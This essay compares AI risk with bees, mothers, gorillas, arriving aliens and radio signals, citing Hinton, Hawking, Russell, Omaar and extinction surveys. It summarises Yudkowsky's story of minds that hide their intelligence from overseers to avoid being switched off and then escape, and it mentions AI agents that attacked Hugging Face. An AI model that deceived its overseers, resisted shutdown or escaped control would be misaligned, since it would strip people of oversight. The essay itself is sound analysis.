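People keep about 100 million hives of honeybees, but manage them for human benefit. They take the honey, replace queens that lay too few eggs, and in America truck most hives to California each winter to pollinate almonds. American beekeepers lost more than half their colonies in the year to April 2025. They need enough hives rather than any particular one, so they can make up such losses by splitting the colonies that survive.

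Being useful hasn't protected bees in general either. People manage only a few of the about 20,000 bee species. The rusty patched bumblebee, a good pollinator, has disappeared from most of its North American range since the 1990s. So the intelligent bees would have been right about honeybees but too optimistic about many other species.

Hinton suggested a more hopeful model at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming much more powerful, though he didn't know how. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

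A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Her care has causes that an AI would not share by default, including hormones and evolution, since mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. A mother's care can also fail when the sacrifice is too great. Thousands of poor mothers in European cities once left babies at foundling hospitals, and many of the babies died. Babies also grow up, but humans might remain dependent on an AI forever.

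Hinton's example shows that a large gap in intelligence is compatible with devoted care, which counts against the claim that indifference is inevitable. But the example doesn't make care likely in a machine, because developers would first have to produce something that serves the same function as the instinct.

### What explains the outcomes

The table lists the weaker party first in each case. It adds the Neanderthals, who were probably closer to us in intelligence than any living animal.

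| Case | Who made or bred whom | Do they communicate? | Do they compete for the same resources? | What happened to the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals and modern humans | Neither | Probably | Yes, for game and shelter | Extinct about 40,000 years ago, though some of their genes survive in us |
| Gorillas and humans | Neither, but they share an ancestor | Barely | Yes, for forest | Endangered, with one population recovering |
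| Sparrows and an owl (fable) | Sparrows plan to rear the owl | Unknown | Unknown, but owls eat sparrows | The story has no ending |
| Keeper and adult chimpanzee | The keeper reared it | Partly | Hardly | Sometimes maimed or killed |
| Treadwell and a grizzly | Neither | Barely | Hardly, but the bear could eat him | Killed |
| Dogs and humans | Humans bred dogs | Partly | Hardly, since owners feed them | Very numerous, but pets live under their owners' control |
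| Honeybees and beekeepers | Keepers breed many of the queens | No | Partly, for honey | Very numerous, but managed for the keepers' benefit |
| Baby and mother | The mother bore the baby | Yes, before it can speak | Partly, for her food and time | Usually well cared for |

Intelligence helps to explain why humans control the fate of gorillas and dogs, but it doesn't explain why dogs are so much more numerous than gorillas, or why wolves are so much rarer than dogs despite being about as clever. The stronger party's interests explain more of these differences. People wanted dogs for hunting, guarding and company, and they wanted the wolves' land for sheep.

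A species' ability to communicate with humans does not reliably predict whether it will survive alongside them. Honeybees can't bargain with anyone, yet there are trillions of them. Neanderthals had children with our ancestors and still disappeared, though nobody knows exactly why. Their populations were small, the climate was unstable, and competition with modern humans may have been only part of the cause.

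The column about making is hard to apply to AI. Dogs and babies exist because of the stronger party, but people are making a system that might become stronger than they are. In the table, only Bostrom's fictional sparrows plan anything similar on behalf of a whole group. The chimpanzee's keeper does something like it on a small scale and can call the police if it goes wrong. No real case combines a weaker party that makes the stronger one, a shared language, and possible competition for land and energy.

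### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

The people who compare humans with bees also claim more broadly that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three relationships. In mutualism, both sides benefit, as when gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among them and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. In avoidance, conflict is worse than keeping away, so swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out. In indifference, one side hardly notices the other, as with humans and plankton. The same people expect a misaligned AI to settle into one of these relationships with humans, and they think catastrophe is much less likely.

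They also reply to the objection that a superintelligence would be far more capable than any animal. They argue that greater ability would make it easier to exterminate humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so ability alone doesn't make extermination more likely. They add that weak groups can do a lot of damage when cornered, which gives a stronger party reason to leave them alone. This applies more to humans than to gorillas, as long as humans can still do such damage.

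This argument is strongest against the idea that a superintelligence would set out to destroy us, and much weaker against the idea that it would harm us as a side effect, which was Hawking's concern. A company that clears a forest for oil palm doesn't compare the cost of exterminating orangutans with the cost of avoiding them, and a more capable company can clear more forest. The argument's proponents accept that indifference has devastated rainforest species, but they still count it as a non-catastrophic outcome. Whether the weaker party survives indifference depends on what the stronger one needs. Our indifference is more dangerous to orangutans, which live where oil palm grows, than to plankton, which live where people can't build.

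Habitat loss is now the main threat to many land animals. A 2019 United Nations-backed assessment estimated that about a million species of animals and plants were at risk of extinction, and found that changes in how people use land and sea had done the most damage to nature.

How common the three peaceful relationships are depends on the reference class. Fewer than 2 per cent of the about 6,000 known mammal species have died out since 1500, though roughly a quarter are threatened. All the non-human great apes survive, but they are endangered. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all have since died out. When humans reached new continents, about 72 per cent of large mammal genera disappeared in North America and 88 per cent in Australia, compared with 18 per cent in Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans from the beginning.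 Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to climate.

Catastrophe looks rare if we count every species that humans ignore, because most of these are small sea creatures or insects that need little of what we want. If we count only large animals that live where humans want to live, it looks common. Which count applies to AI depends on how much of the Earth a superintelligence would want to use.

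## Aliens on their way to Earth as a reason to prepare

People who compare AI with aliens on their way to Earth argue that when something powerful is coming and nobody knows its intentions, people should prepare before it arrives. They don't claim to know how much of the planet a superintelligence would want.

### Versions of the argument

Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote the best-known version in 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending us the message "We'll arrive in a few decades". They wrote that we probably wouldn't just reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that "this is more or less what is happening with AI". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. People often credit the passage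 to Hawking alone, and its wording varies. The aliens send "a text message" in the Huffington Post version from April, which *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces in part, and "a message" in the Independent version of 1 May.

Russell turned the message into an email in *Human Compatible*. As Time retells it, the aliens write, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell's own forecast for superintelligence was longer. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him as expecting it in "say eighty years", and takes him to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. By 2023 Russell thought AI was likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. But he was heartened that March when more than 30,000 people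 joined him in signing an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and said humanity had "returned to the office".

In the 2025 essay *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a ship bringing thirty aliens to Earth, without most of what makes aliens frightening. They are small and unarmed, their technology is no better than ours, they breed about as fast as humans, and no more ships are coming. But each alien has an IQ of 300. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so on a normal curve the cleverest of eight billion people would score about 195. No test could measure 300, so the number just means far cleverer than anyone alive. Dynomight thinks most people would find the ship worrying, and argues that an AI that clever might arrive in the next few decades and can be thought of as an alien, since nobody knows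 what it would be like.

Hinton has compared AI to aliens for years, sometimes as already here and sometimes as still on their way. In 2023 he told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had already landed and we hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English" (*Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*). An anonymous blog post, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), quotes him as saying that if an invasion fleet much smarter than humanity were due in ten years, the whole world would be terrified and united in preparing for it. Infobae's *El 'padrino de la IA' advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Guardian interview in which he said that we are creating beings of a different kind and have only a couple of years to adapt.

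### What the argument claims

These versions differ in detail, but the argument behind them is roughly this:

1. **Arrival.** Something more capable than humans is coming, or may well be.
2. **Unknown intentions.** Nobody knows whether it will be good for us.
3. **Useful time.** There is time before it arrives, and what people do with that time can improve the outcome.
4. **Conclusion.** People should use the time to prepare.

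The analogy gives a reason to prepare without assuming that the arrival will be fatal. Hawking and his co-authors called AI potentially "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history", and ended by asking what we can do now to improve our chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks. Someone who expected the aliens to bring a cure for cancer could still want to prepare for them. Hinton's invasion fleet is a poorer version because it assumes the visitors are hostile, and people disagree about whether AI will be.

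As Dynomight acknowledges, the argument also doesn't establish how much to prepare, or how. A reader objected that almost everything carries some risk, so one has to ask how large this one is, what reducing it would cost and how it compares with others. Dynomight agreed that anyone advocating a particular policy has to make that comparison. Dynomight thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending a lot, but isn't sure what to spend it on.

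The anthill argument is based on something that really happens, whereas nobody has ever received a message from aliens. The arrival argument appeals to consistency. If we would think it foolish to ignore the aliens, we should think it foolish to ignore AI, provided that our reasons for preparing are the same. The argument doesn't depend on whether people really would unite against a fleet, as Hinton predicts. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change since at least 1990, and global emissions have risen since then. That is evidence that people can be slow to act on a distant threat, but not that they are right to be slow.

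In the analogy, the aliens have announced that they are coming, so their existence is settled, while superintelligence is still a forecast. One reader on the forum Hacker News dismissed Dynomight's argument because today's AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm" and not an alien with an IQ of 300. Others replied that the argument is about the next few decades, and that it combines two questions: how likely such an AI is, and what would happen if it came. The analogy helps only with the second question, so someone who is confident that no such AI will arrive this century can accept everything Dynomight says about the aliens without worrying about superintelligence.

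Scott Alexander, another blogger, has used an approaching starship to mock the idea that not knowing what will happen is a reason to expect that all will be well. But we fear aliens partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) lists ways an arrival could go wrong, including alien diseases, the destruction of our habitat for resources, and accidental extermination through miscommunication or indifference. An AI would bring no germs from another planet, though it could want resources or misunderstand us. Dynomight's version avoids this problem because its aliens have no weapons or diseases, so the reader has only their intelligence to worry about.

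### AI arrives in stages

AI developers release a new system every few months, and researchers can study each one before the next appears. Hawking's aliens, by contrast, arrive fully developed, and nobody can examine one or test a way of dealing with it until they land.

This weakens the case for doing everything now, because a safety method designed in 2014 for an unknown machine might have been useless for the language models that companies built. Sometimes it makes sense to wait until there is something to test, and then correct mistakes as they appear. But preparation is also more likely to work than it would be for aliens, which is a reason to do some of it now. People who expect superintelligence can run experiments on its predecessors, such as the 2025 experiments on covert behaviour, while people given thirty years' warning of aliens could do little except build weapons and argue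 about what to say.

Stages also allow for small disasters before a large one. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Hinton compares the attack on Hugging Face with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He expects the AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a huge power cut or a week without a working financial system. He thinks we could recover, and that it might finally make people pay attention.

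The history of nuclear power suggests that warnings help only if the right people learn from them. After Three Mile Island, American power companies improved operator training and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The Soviet Union had a warning in 1975, when a reactor of the Chernobyl type partly melted down near Leningrad. Officials didn't tell operators elsewhere everything they had learned, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded eleven years later. An AI company that hides its accidents from its competitors could likewise keep them from learning from those accidents.

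Gradual arrival also makes it harder to notice that anything has arrived. A spaceship over London would end the debate about whether aliens exist, but there may be no comparable event for AI. Hinton's remark about aliens who speak good English is about this problem. In the abstract for his lecture *Living with Alien Beings*, he said he would speculate on why the public isn't more scared, and attacked the "crazy idea" that language models are just "stochastic parrots", which produce likely strings of words without understanding them. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he has also compared current AI to a cute tiger cub. The owner of a cub sees it every day and can easily put off deciding what to do when it grows up.

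We can learn from mistakes only if we survive them. Hinton says that if AI takes control there will be no second chance. If he is right, learning as we go works only until the first system that could take over and would try. We may not know in advance which system that is, so some of the preparation has to come early.

### People could decline to build it

The most important difference between the two cases is that the aliens come whatever we do, while AI exists only because people build it. A government could therefore forbid the training of a superintelligence, or a company could decide not to attempt it.

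Hinton's bus is a better analogy here than his fleet, because people can choose not to board a bus. In the October interview he said that if someone tells you there is a 10 per cent chance that the bus will crash, you don't get on it. He also said that humanity might turn out to have been better off if it had never developed AI, although he doesn't call himself a pessimist and still thinks AI could bring a wonderful future. The fleet analogy doesn't fit that remark, because humanity would not have developed the aliens or chosen whether they came.

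The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, noted that Hawking had warned against both meeting advanced aliens and developing full AI. Livio wrote that these warnings, taken seriously, could imply that we should neither search for the aliens nor try to build the machines. In their article, Hawking and his co-authors instead take AI research for granted and call for more work on safety, just as people would prepare for aliens they couldn't stop. Comparing AI to an alien arrival can make AI seem inevitable without any argument that it is.

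The possibility of refusing to build the AI weakens the argument in one respect, because refusing may be wiser than preparing. But it strengthens the broader case for acting before the AI arrives, because there is more to decide and the decision may be impossible to reverse. Even a delay could be valuable, and we couldn't ask for one from aliens already on their way. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and use the extra time wisely.

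The alien story also leaves out what we might lose by not building AI. Hawking and his co-authors hoped that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. If it could, refusing to build it would leave people to die of diseases it might have cured. If the aliens turned back, we would lose nothing we had been counting on.

It is also unclear who could refuse to build AI. The journalist Ben Lazarus reported in 2023 that Hinton saw no chance whatsoever of a pause, because if the West paused, China wouldn't. For a single company, its competitors' systems are rather like the aliens, since they will come whatever that company does. Unlike a passenger who stays off the bus, a company that stops building AI is as exposed as anyone else to the AI that others build. Companies and governments would therefore have to refuse together. If they can't agree, AI is closer to the alien fleet than this disanalogy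 suggests, and people would have to prepare for something they can't prevent.

Russell warns about AI, but he also helped to develop the field and co-wrote its standard textbook. Time therefore describes him as having spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of his metaphorical aliens. AI differs from an alien arrival in that some of the people best able to prepare for it are also bringing it about.

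### AI systems are many, and they are products

An alien civilisation would have a long history unknown to us. AI systems have short histories that their makers at least partly know, and they learn from human writing. They are also products with owners, whom courts can hold responsible and regulators can inspect.

One Hacker News reader concluded that the argument fails because people can easily terminate a computer program. Another replied that OpenAI couldn't even terminate GPT-4o, which wasn't a superintelligence. OpenAI had withdrawn that model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days because users were upset, but retired it from ChatGPT the following February. The example therefore shows only that customers can delay a shutdown. A better reply from the same discussion is that people are already connecting AI to infrastructure and military systems. If a country depended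 on an AI to run its power grid, turning it off might cost lives even if the AI didn't resist.

Another reader thought the real danger was a group of machines with an IQ of 300 that obeyed whoever had made them. A dictator with such machines would be terrifying, but this danger would call for different preparations. People would need to keep power over AI widely distributed and hold its owners accountable for how they used it. These precautions might fail against a machine with its own goals, since its owner would be just another obstacle to them. The alien analogy illustrates only the danger from that kind of machine, so someone who relied on it alone could overlook the danger from a dictator.

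Hinton complains that technology firms insist on making AI more intelligent without paying enough attention to its other characteristics (Fakti.bg, *Geoffrey Hinton*). At a conference earlier in 2026, he argued that competition between warring bands had made our ancestors loyal to strong leaders and "extremely nasty to the other tribe" (Fortune, 2026). Nobody chose those traits, and firms competing to sell the most capable system might likewise produce traits that nobody wanted, though they can also train against them.

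AI is also easy to copy because it is a product. One reader of the essay thought that the thirty aliens would probably be fine for the first two hundred years, and that the risk would grow as their population approached 100,000. Thirty aliens would become only about 1,600 in two centuries if their population grew by 2 per cent a year, which is close to the fastest that the world's population has ever grown. An AI company with enough computers can start thousands of copies of a system in a day. On Hacker News, someone who found thirty aliens unthreatening changed their mind when another reader suggested that a rich person might clone them.

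Dynomight deliberately left copying out because some people think AI will need too much computing power to multiply quickly, and they would reject a story that assumed it could. Dynomight wanted the scenario that "requires the fewest assumptions", not the most likely one. This makes the essay harder to dispute, but a reader who isn't afraid of thirty aliens hasn't yet considered the case where AI does multiply quickly, which may be more realistic.

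Having many AI systems could also make people safer. Separate AIs with different goals might expose or restrain one another, whereas the crew of a single ship would presumably cooperate. Developers can't fully rely on this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. The case for preparing is stronger because AI systems are products, and owners and regulators can influence a product in ways that nobody could influence an alien. This also makes AI less like a single foreign power, which is a reason to doubt any plan that consists mainly of defending humanity against one enemy.

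### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) also has aliens, but nobody is waiting for them to arrive. He wrote it to illustrate what could happen if a mind thought much faster than the people in charge of it. The humans in the story represent the AI, and the aliens are their overseers.

The story is set in a world like ours, but where people are so much cleverer that an Einstein is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern. Scientists realise that the changes form a picture, and when more pictures arrive years later, they work out the physics of another universe. They eventually learn that they are living in a computer simulation, and that its makers are slow, not very bright creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The humans fear that the aliens will switch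 them off, so they hide how clever they are. Without the aliens ever suspecting anything, they get access to the aliens' internet and trick someone into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines.

In a later video version, the humans work for a million years while about three hours pass for the aliens, which makes the humans roughly three billion times faster. Three hours gives the aliens little time even to discuss whether to connect the simulation to the internet, so they haven't been especially careless.

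Critics object that the story gives its fast thinkers ample time and computing power. The humans in it have a whole universe to work in, including laboratories for real experiments, while an AI has only the computers its owners provide. Until it takes control of something, the rest of the world has far more computing power and nearly all of the laboratories. An AI would have to gain those resources without anyone stopping it, and the story leaves out this large part of the task.

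Thinking faster also doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Suppose a project needs *A* years of thought and *B* years of waiting for experiments, one after the other. A mind *s* times as fast as a human's would need *A*/*s* + *B* years. If *A* and *B* are both one year, a human needs two years, and a mind a thousand times faster needs a year and about nine hours. Speed would help much more with breaking into software, where an attacker can often see the result of an attempt within seconds.

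The critics also doubt that anyone could learn so much from so little. Four of the pictures contain about 17 million bits of information, and each bit can at most halve the number of possibilities, but this only sets an upper limit on how much anyone could learn from them. The humans in the story infer how the aliens probably reproduce. Countless different biologies would fit a film of someone holding up a rock, and people can't decide between explanations that fit the evidence equally well just by thinking more.

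The aliens in the story are also dealing with their first simulated civilisation. Real developers will have worked with weaker systems for years before they encounter a superintelligence, and some of those systems will have misbehaved. A developer who had caught an AI sending suspicious emails to a laboratory would watch the next one more closely.

Defenders answer that the story is meant to explain why a very superhuman AI would be dangerous if it were misaligned and nobody had taken serious precautions. For that purpose, it doesn't have to be realistic about computers. But it may make the motive for escaping seem more natural than it is. Readers sympathise with people who don't want to die and easily accept that they would deceive their captors. The argument that an AI would have a similar motive is that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals.

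A speed advantage far smaller than three billion could still cause trouble. A fast language model can write about 75 words a second, roughly thirty times as fast as a person speaks. If a system could do all its work at thirty times human speed, it would get through 75 days of continuous human work between 6 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday. Its overseers would then have to find out what it had done, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had to do.

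## Aliens hearing our radio signals as a reason not to act

Hawking and Russell imagined aliens who announce their arrival, and used them to argue for preparing. Some people who oppose restrictions on AI have an alien argument of their own, about aliens who have announced nothing and may not exist:

1. **Possibility.** Radio signals from Earth might lead hostile aliens to us, and they might wipe us out.
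2. **Inaction.** Nobody restricts broadcasting to prevent this, and nobody should.
3. **Likeness.** The danger from superintelligence is just as speculative.
4. **Conclusion.** Nobody should restrict AI to prevent it.

The argument works only if we are right to ignore the aliens and our reason for ignoring them also applies to AI. Nobody restricts broadcasting, but that doesn't show we are right, because people often ignore real dangers. Builders, for example, kept using asbestos for decades after doctors had linked it to lung disease.

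### Omaar's comparison with an alien invasion

The closest published argument is *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*, by the policy analyst Hodan Omaar, from June 2023. AI researchers and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar objected that they had given no evidence, but she recognised that claims about the future are hard to refute, since something may be possible without being probable. So she applied their reasoning to aliens. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens might exist, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced ones might conquer any planet they could reach. Yet countries still explore space, governments don't restrict the development of better spacecraft for fear of contact with a hostile species, and no world leader ranks defence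 against aliens with preparing for pandemics. Omaar concluded that governments shouldn't slow AI down for equally speculative reasons.

She never mentions radio. The radio version is closer to AI in one way, because people send radio signals every day and could stop. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes the comparison in half a sentence, saying that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

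The economist Wim Naudé discusses both radio and AI, and he also opposes a halt to AI development. But in *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (Daily Maverick, 2024), he calls it foolish for humanity to broadcast its existence, so he doesn't think we are right to ignore aliens. He wants humanity to have AI partly as a defence against alien AI.

Even if the two dangers were exactly alike, the comparison would show only that we should treat them alike. Omaar expects her readers to find precautions against aliens absurd and so give up on precautions against AI. But someone who shares Hawking's worry about aliens could accept her comparison and decide that both dangers deserve more attention.

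### How far away aliens could hear us

Radio signals leave Earth in two ways. Leakage spills into space from transmissions made for other purposes, such as phone networks, television and radar. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to aliens.

In *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), Sheikh, Huston and colleagues calculated how far away a civilisation with our own technology could detect us. For radio, they assumed that a telescope like the Square Kilometre Array, which is still under construction, would point at Earth for an hour and need a signal five times as strong as the noise.

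| What aliens might detect | Greatest distance in light-years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution in the atmosphere | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Aliens at the nearest star after the Sun, 4.2 light-years away, would be slightly too far to pick up our phone signals, although the paper notes that its figure for those signals is probably too low. Planetary radar carries much further because it concentrates its power in a narrow beam. Along that beam, the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico was as bright as a transmitter sending 20 trillion watts in every direction, about as much as all of humanity uses. But the beam covered only a tiny part of the sky at any time, so aliens would have had to be in its path and listening at the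 right moment.

The radar signals and NASA's transmissions to spacecraft haven't yet travelled the distances in the table. Astronomers began using planetary radar in the early 1960s, so its signals can't have reached anyone more than 70 light-years away.

Aliens who could cross interstellar space would presumably have better telescopes than ours. A signal fades with the square of the distance, so a receiver 100 times as sensitive can detect it from ten times as far away. With such a receiver, aliens could detect our phones from 40 light-years away instead of four, which covers about a thousand times as much space. They might not need the phones, because Earth's atmosphere has contained a lot of oxygen for about two billion years. A good enough telescope could detect that sign of life even if we switched off every transmitter.

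### The dispute over sending messages

In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo beamed a short message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that anyone who received such a message might be hostile. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes a more extreme idea from a 1971 conference of American and Soviet scientists engaged in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer James Elliot proposed getting rid of the two countries' nuclear arsenals by combining them in one huge explosion far from Earth, whose X-rays might alert other civilisations to our existence.

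Later transmissions were less ambitious. In 2010 a Dutch radio telescope sent an invitation to a Klingon opera towards the star Arcturus, and the electronics chain Dixons had its *Star Wars*-themed advertisements beamed into space. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, these stunts hardly mattered to humanity's safety, since far more powerful signals had already gone out. The blog based this on the San Marino scale, which researchers use to rate transmissions from 1 to 10 by how easy they are to detect and how much they reveal about us. The most far-reaching messages had scored 8, and even planetary radar, which isn't meant for aliens, scores 6.

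In a television series the same year, Hawking gave his best-known warning, that a visit from aliens might turn out for us as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. He had no objection to listening, and in 2015 he helped launch Breakthrough Listen, a large search for alien signals. Other scientists share his doubts about alien goodwill. Mind Matters' *SETI Director Warns* (2021) quotes the SETI researcher Andrew Siemion, who sees no reason to think that "technological advancement and altruism or morality are somehow linked". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about machines.

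Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that silence is the best policy for any civilisation. He draws on the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, in which every civilisation hides because it can't know the intentions of the others or how fast their technology will advance. He presents the problem as a game in which Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and aliens who hear a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. He scores a strike as −1 for Earth and everything else as 0, so broadcasting can never do better than silence and may do worse.

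That result depends on scoring a friendly reply as 0. Frank Drake, who made the first search for alien radio signals in 1960, expected aliens to give us "vast libraries of useful information". Suppose a friendly reply is worth *g*, on a scale where destruction is worth −1, and that broadcasting brings a friendly reply with probability *f* and a strike with probability *q*. Broadcasting is worthwhile if *f* × *g* is greater than *q*. Nobody knows *f*, *g* or *q*, so the game can't settle the dispute.

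Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, takes alien dangers seriously but calls the risk from sending messages "minuscule". He expects less than one civilisation per galaxy. He also expects an advanced civilisation to spread in all directions as fast as it can. If it spreads at close to the speed of light, a message from us wouldn't bring it here any sooner. He is more worried about listening, because an alien message might contain the design for a computer and an AI program to run on it.

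The claim that nobody takes precautions is only partly true. No government restricts ordinary broadcasting because of aliens. But under a declaration that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989, which has no legal force, anyone who detects an alien signal should not reply before international consultations. Deliberate messages are the one kind of transmission that people could give up almost without noticing, and in 2015 a group that included Elon Musk signed a statement that nobody should send one until there had been a worldwide discussion.

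### A rule for deciding when to act

Both the people who leave radio alone and the people who want a discussion before any message could be right, because they are considering different actions. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, *r* the share of that probability which an action would remove, *L* the loss, and *c* the cost of the action, including any benefits it gives up. The expected loss is *p* × *L*. The action is worth taking when

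*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The numbers in this table are made up to show how the rule works. *L* is $10 quadrillion throughout, or about $1.2 million for every person alive.

| Action | *p* | *r* | *p* × *r* × *L* | *c* | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off all radio | 1 in a billion | 1/2 | $5 million | $100 trillion | No |
| Require a discussion before any deliberate message to aliens | 1 in a billion | 1/10 | $1 million | $200,000 | Yes |
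| Require safety tests for AI, with a worried person's *p* | 1 in 100 | 1/20 | $5 trillion | $500 billion | Yes |
| Require the same tests, with a sceptic's *p* | 1 in a million | 1/20 | $500 million | $500 billion | No |

Both radio measures address the same remote danger. Switching off all radio fails a cost-benefit test by a factor of 20 million, while discussing the danger passes because it costs so little. So it can be reasonable to keep broadcasting even if it is unreasonable to ignore the aliens altogether. The argument from radio works only if ignoring them is reasonable.

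Whether the AI tests are worth their cost depends on *p*. They break even when *p* equals *c* divided by *r* × *L*, which is 1 in 1,000. A worried person and a sceptic can disagree about *p* and still agree about the tests, as long as their estimates are both above 1 in 1,000 or both below it. A cheaper measure, such as a $5 billion research programme that removed 1 per cent of the risk, would break even at a lower value of *p*, 1 in 20,000.

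The rule can also count against acting on a serious danger, because *r* may be zero or negative. If careful countries stopped developing AI and careless ones didn't, the chance of a catastrophe could rise.

### Where the two cases differ

People have searched for aliens for more than sixty years without finding any sign of them, whereas companies are trying to build a superintelligence, though nobody has built one yet. Omaar complained in 2023 that the signatories had no evidence, but that was before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack came nowhere near killing anyone, but it is a documented case of AI systems doing serious unauthorised damage in pursuit of a goal, and no equivalent case exists for aliens.

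Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that everyone knows the story of runaway AI from science fiction, and the same is true of alien invasion. Charbonneau argues that SETI researchers projected their fears about technology onto other worlds. During the nuclear arms race they asked whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after discovering radio, and in 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky listed the creation of artificial beings among the crises that might be fatal to a civilisation. If Charbonneau is right, fear of aliens is weak evidence about what aliens are like. But the fears about technology may still have been justified, since the nuclear weapons were real.

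The two dangers also differ in how much we contribute to them. A superintelligence will exist only if people build one, so *r* could in principle be as high as 1. For radio, *r* must be much lower, because we can't call back the signals that have already left, and the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere would still give us away.

The two dangers also have different timescales. If hostile aliens live 50 light-years away, a signal takes 50 years to reach them, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 500 to reach us. Many AI researchers expect systems that outperform people at every task within decades, though sceptics who compare the worry with overpopulation on Mars disagree. It is more reasonable to leave the alien problem to our descendants, who would have centuries to build defences.

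People can also watch AI for signs that the danger is growing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* doubts that a rogue AI would cause our extinction, but it describes checkpoints on any path to that outcome that would help show when the risk deserved priority. With aliens, we might see no warning between sending a signal and being attacked.

The comparison is most misleading about what we would have to give up. Switching off all radio would cut off mobile phones, ground most aircraft and leave spacecraft without instructions. Very few AI proposals are that drastic. Persuasion's article is scornful of the panic but still agrees that advanced AI needs an appropriate regulatory framework. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be a closer match for switching off radio, since it could mean giving up cures for diseases. Justifying a ban would therefore take a much higher *p* or *r* than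 justifying safety tests.

### Estimates of the chance of extinction

In late 2023 AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

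The answers weren't very stable. Some respondents were asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI systems, and their median was 10 per cent. That is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

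The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a tournament in late 2022, which AI as Normal Technology considers the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

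Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026 and events like the attack on Hugging Face. Even the superforecasters' median estimate is nearly four times the 1 in 1,000 at which the hypothetical safety tests become worthwhile. But about a quarter of the superforecasters put the risk so close to zero that they would probably reject the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that people should ask the same of anyone who gives such an estimate for AI. They recognise three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to work from a reliable theory, but nobody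 has one for how technology and governments will develop. The third, used when neither is available, is to trust the forecaster's judgment, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting extinction.

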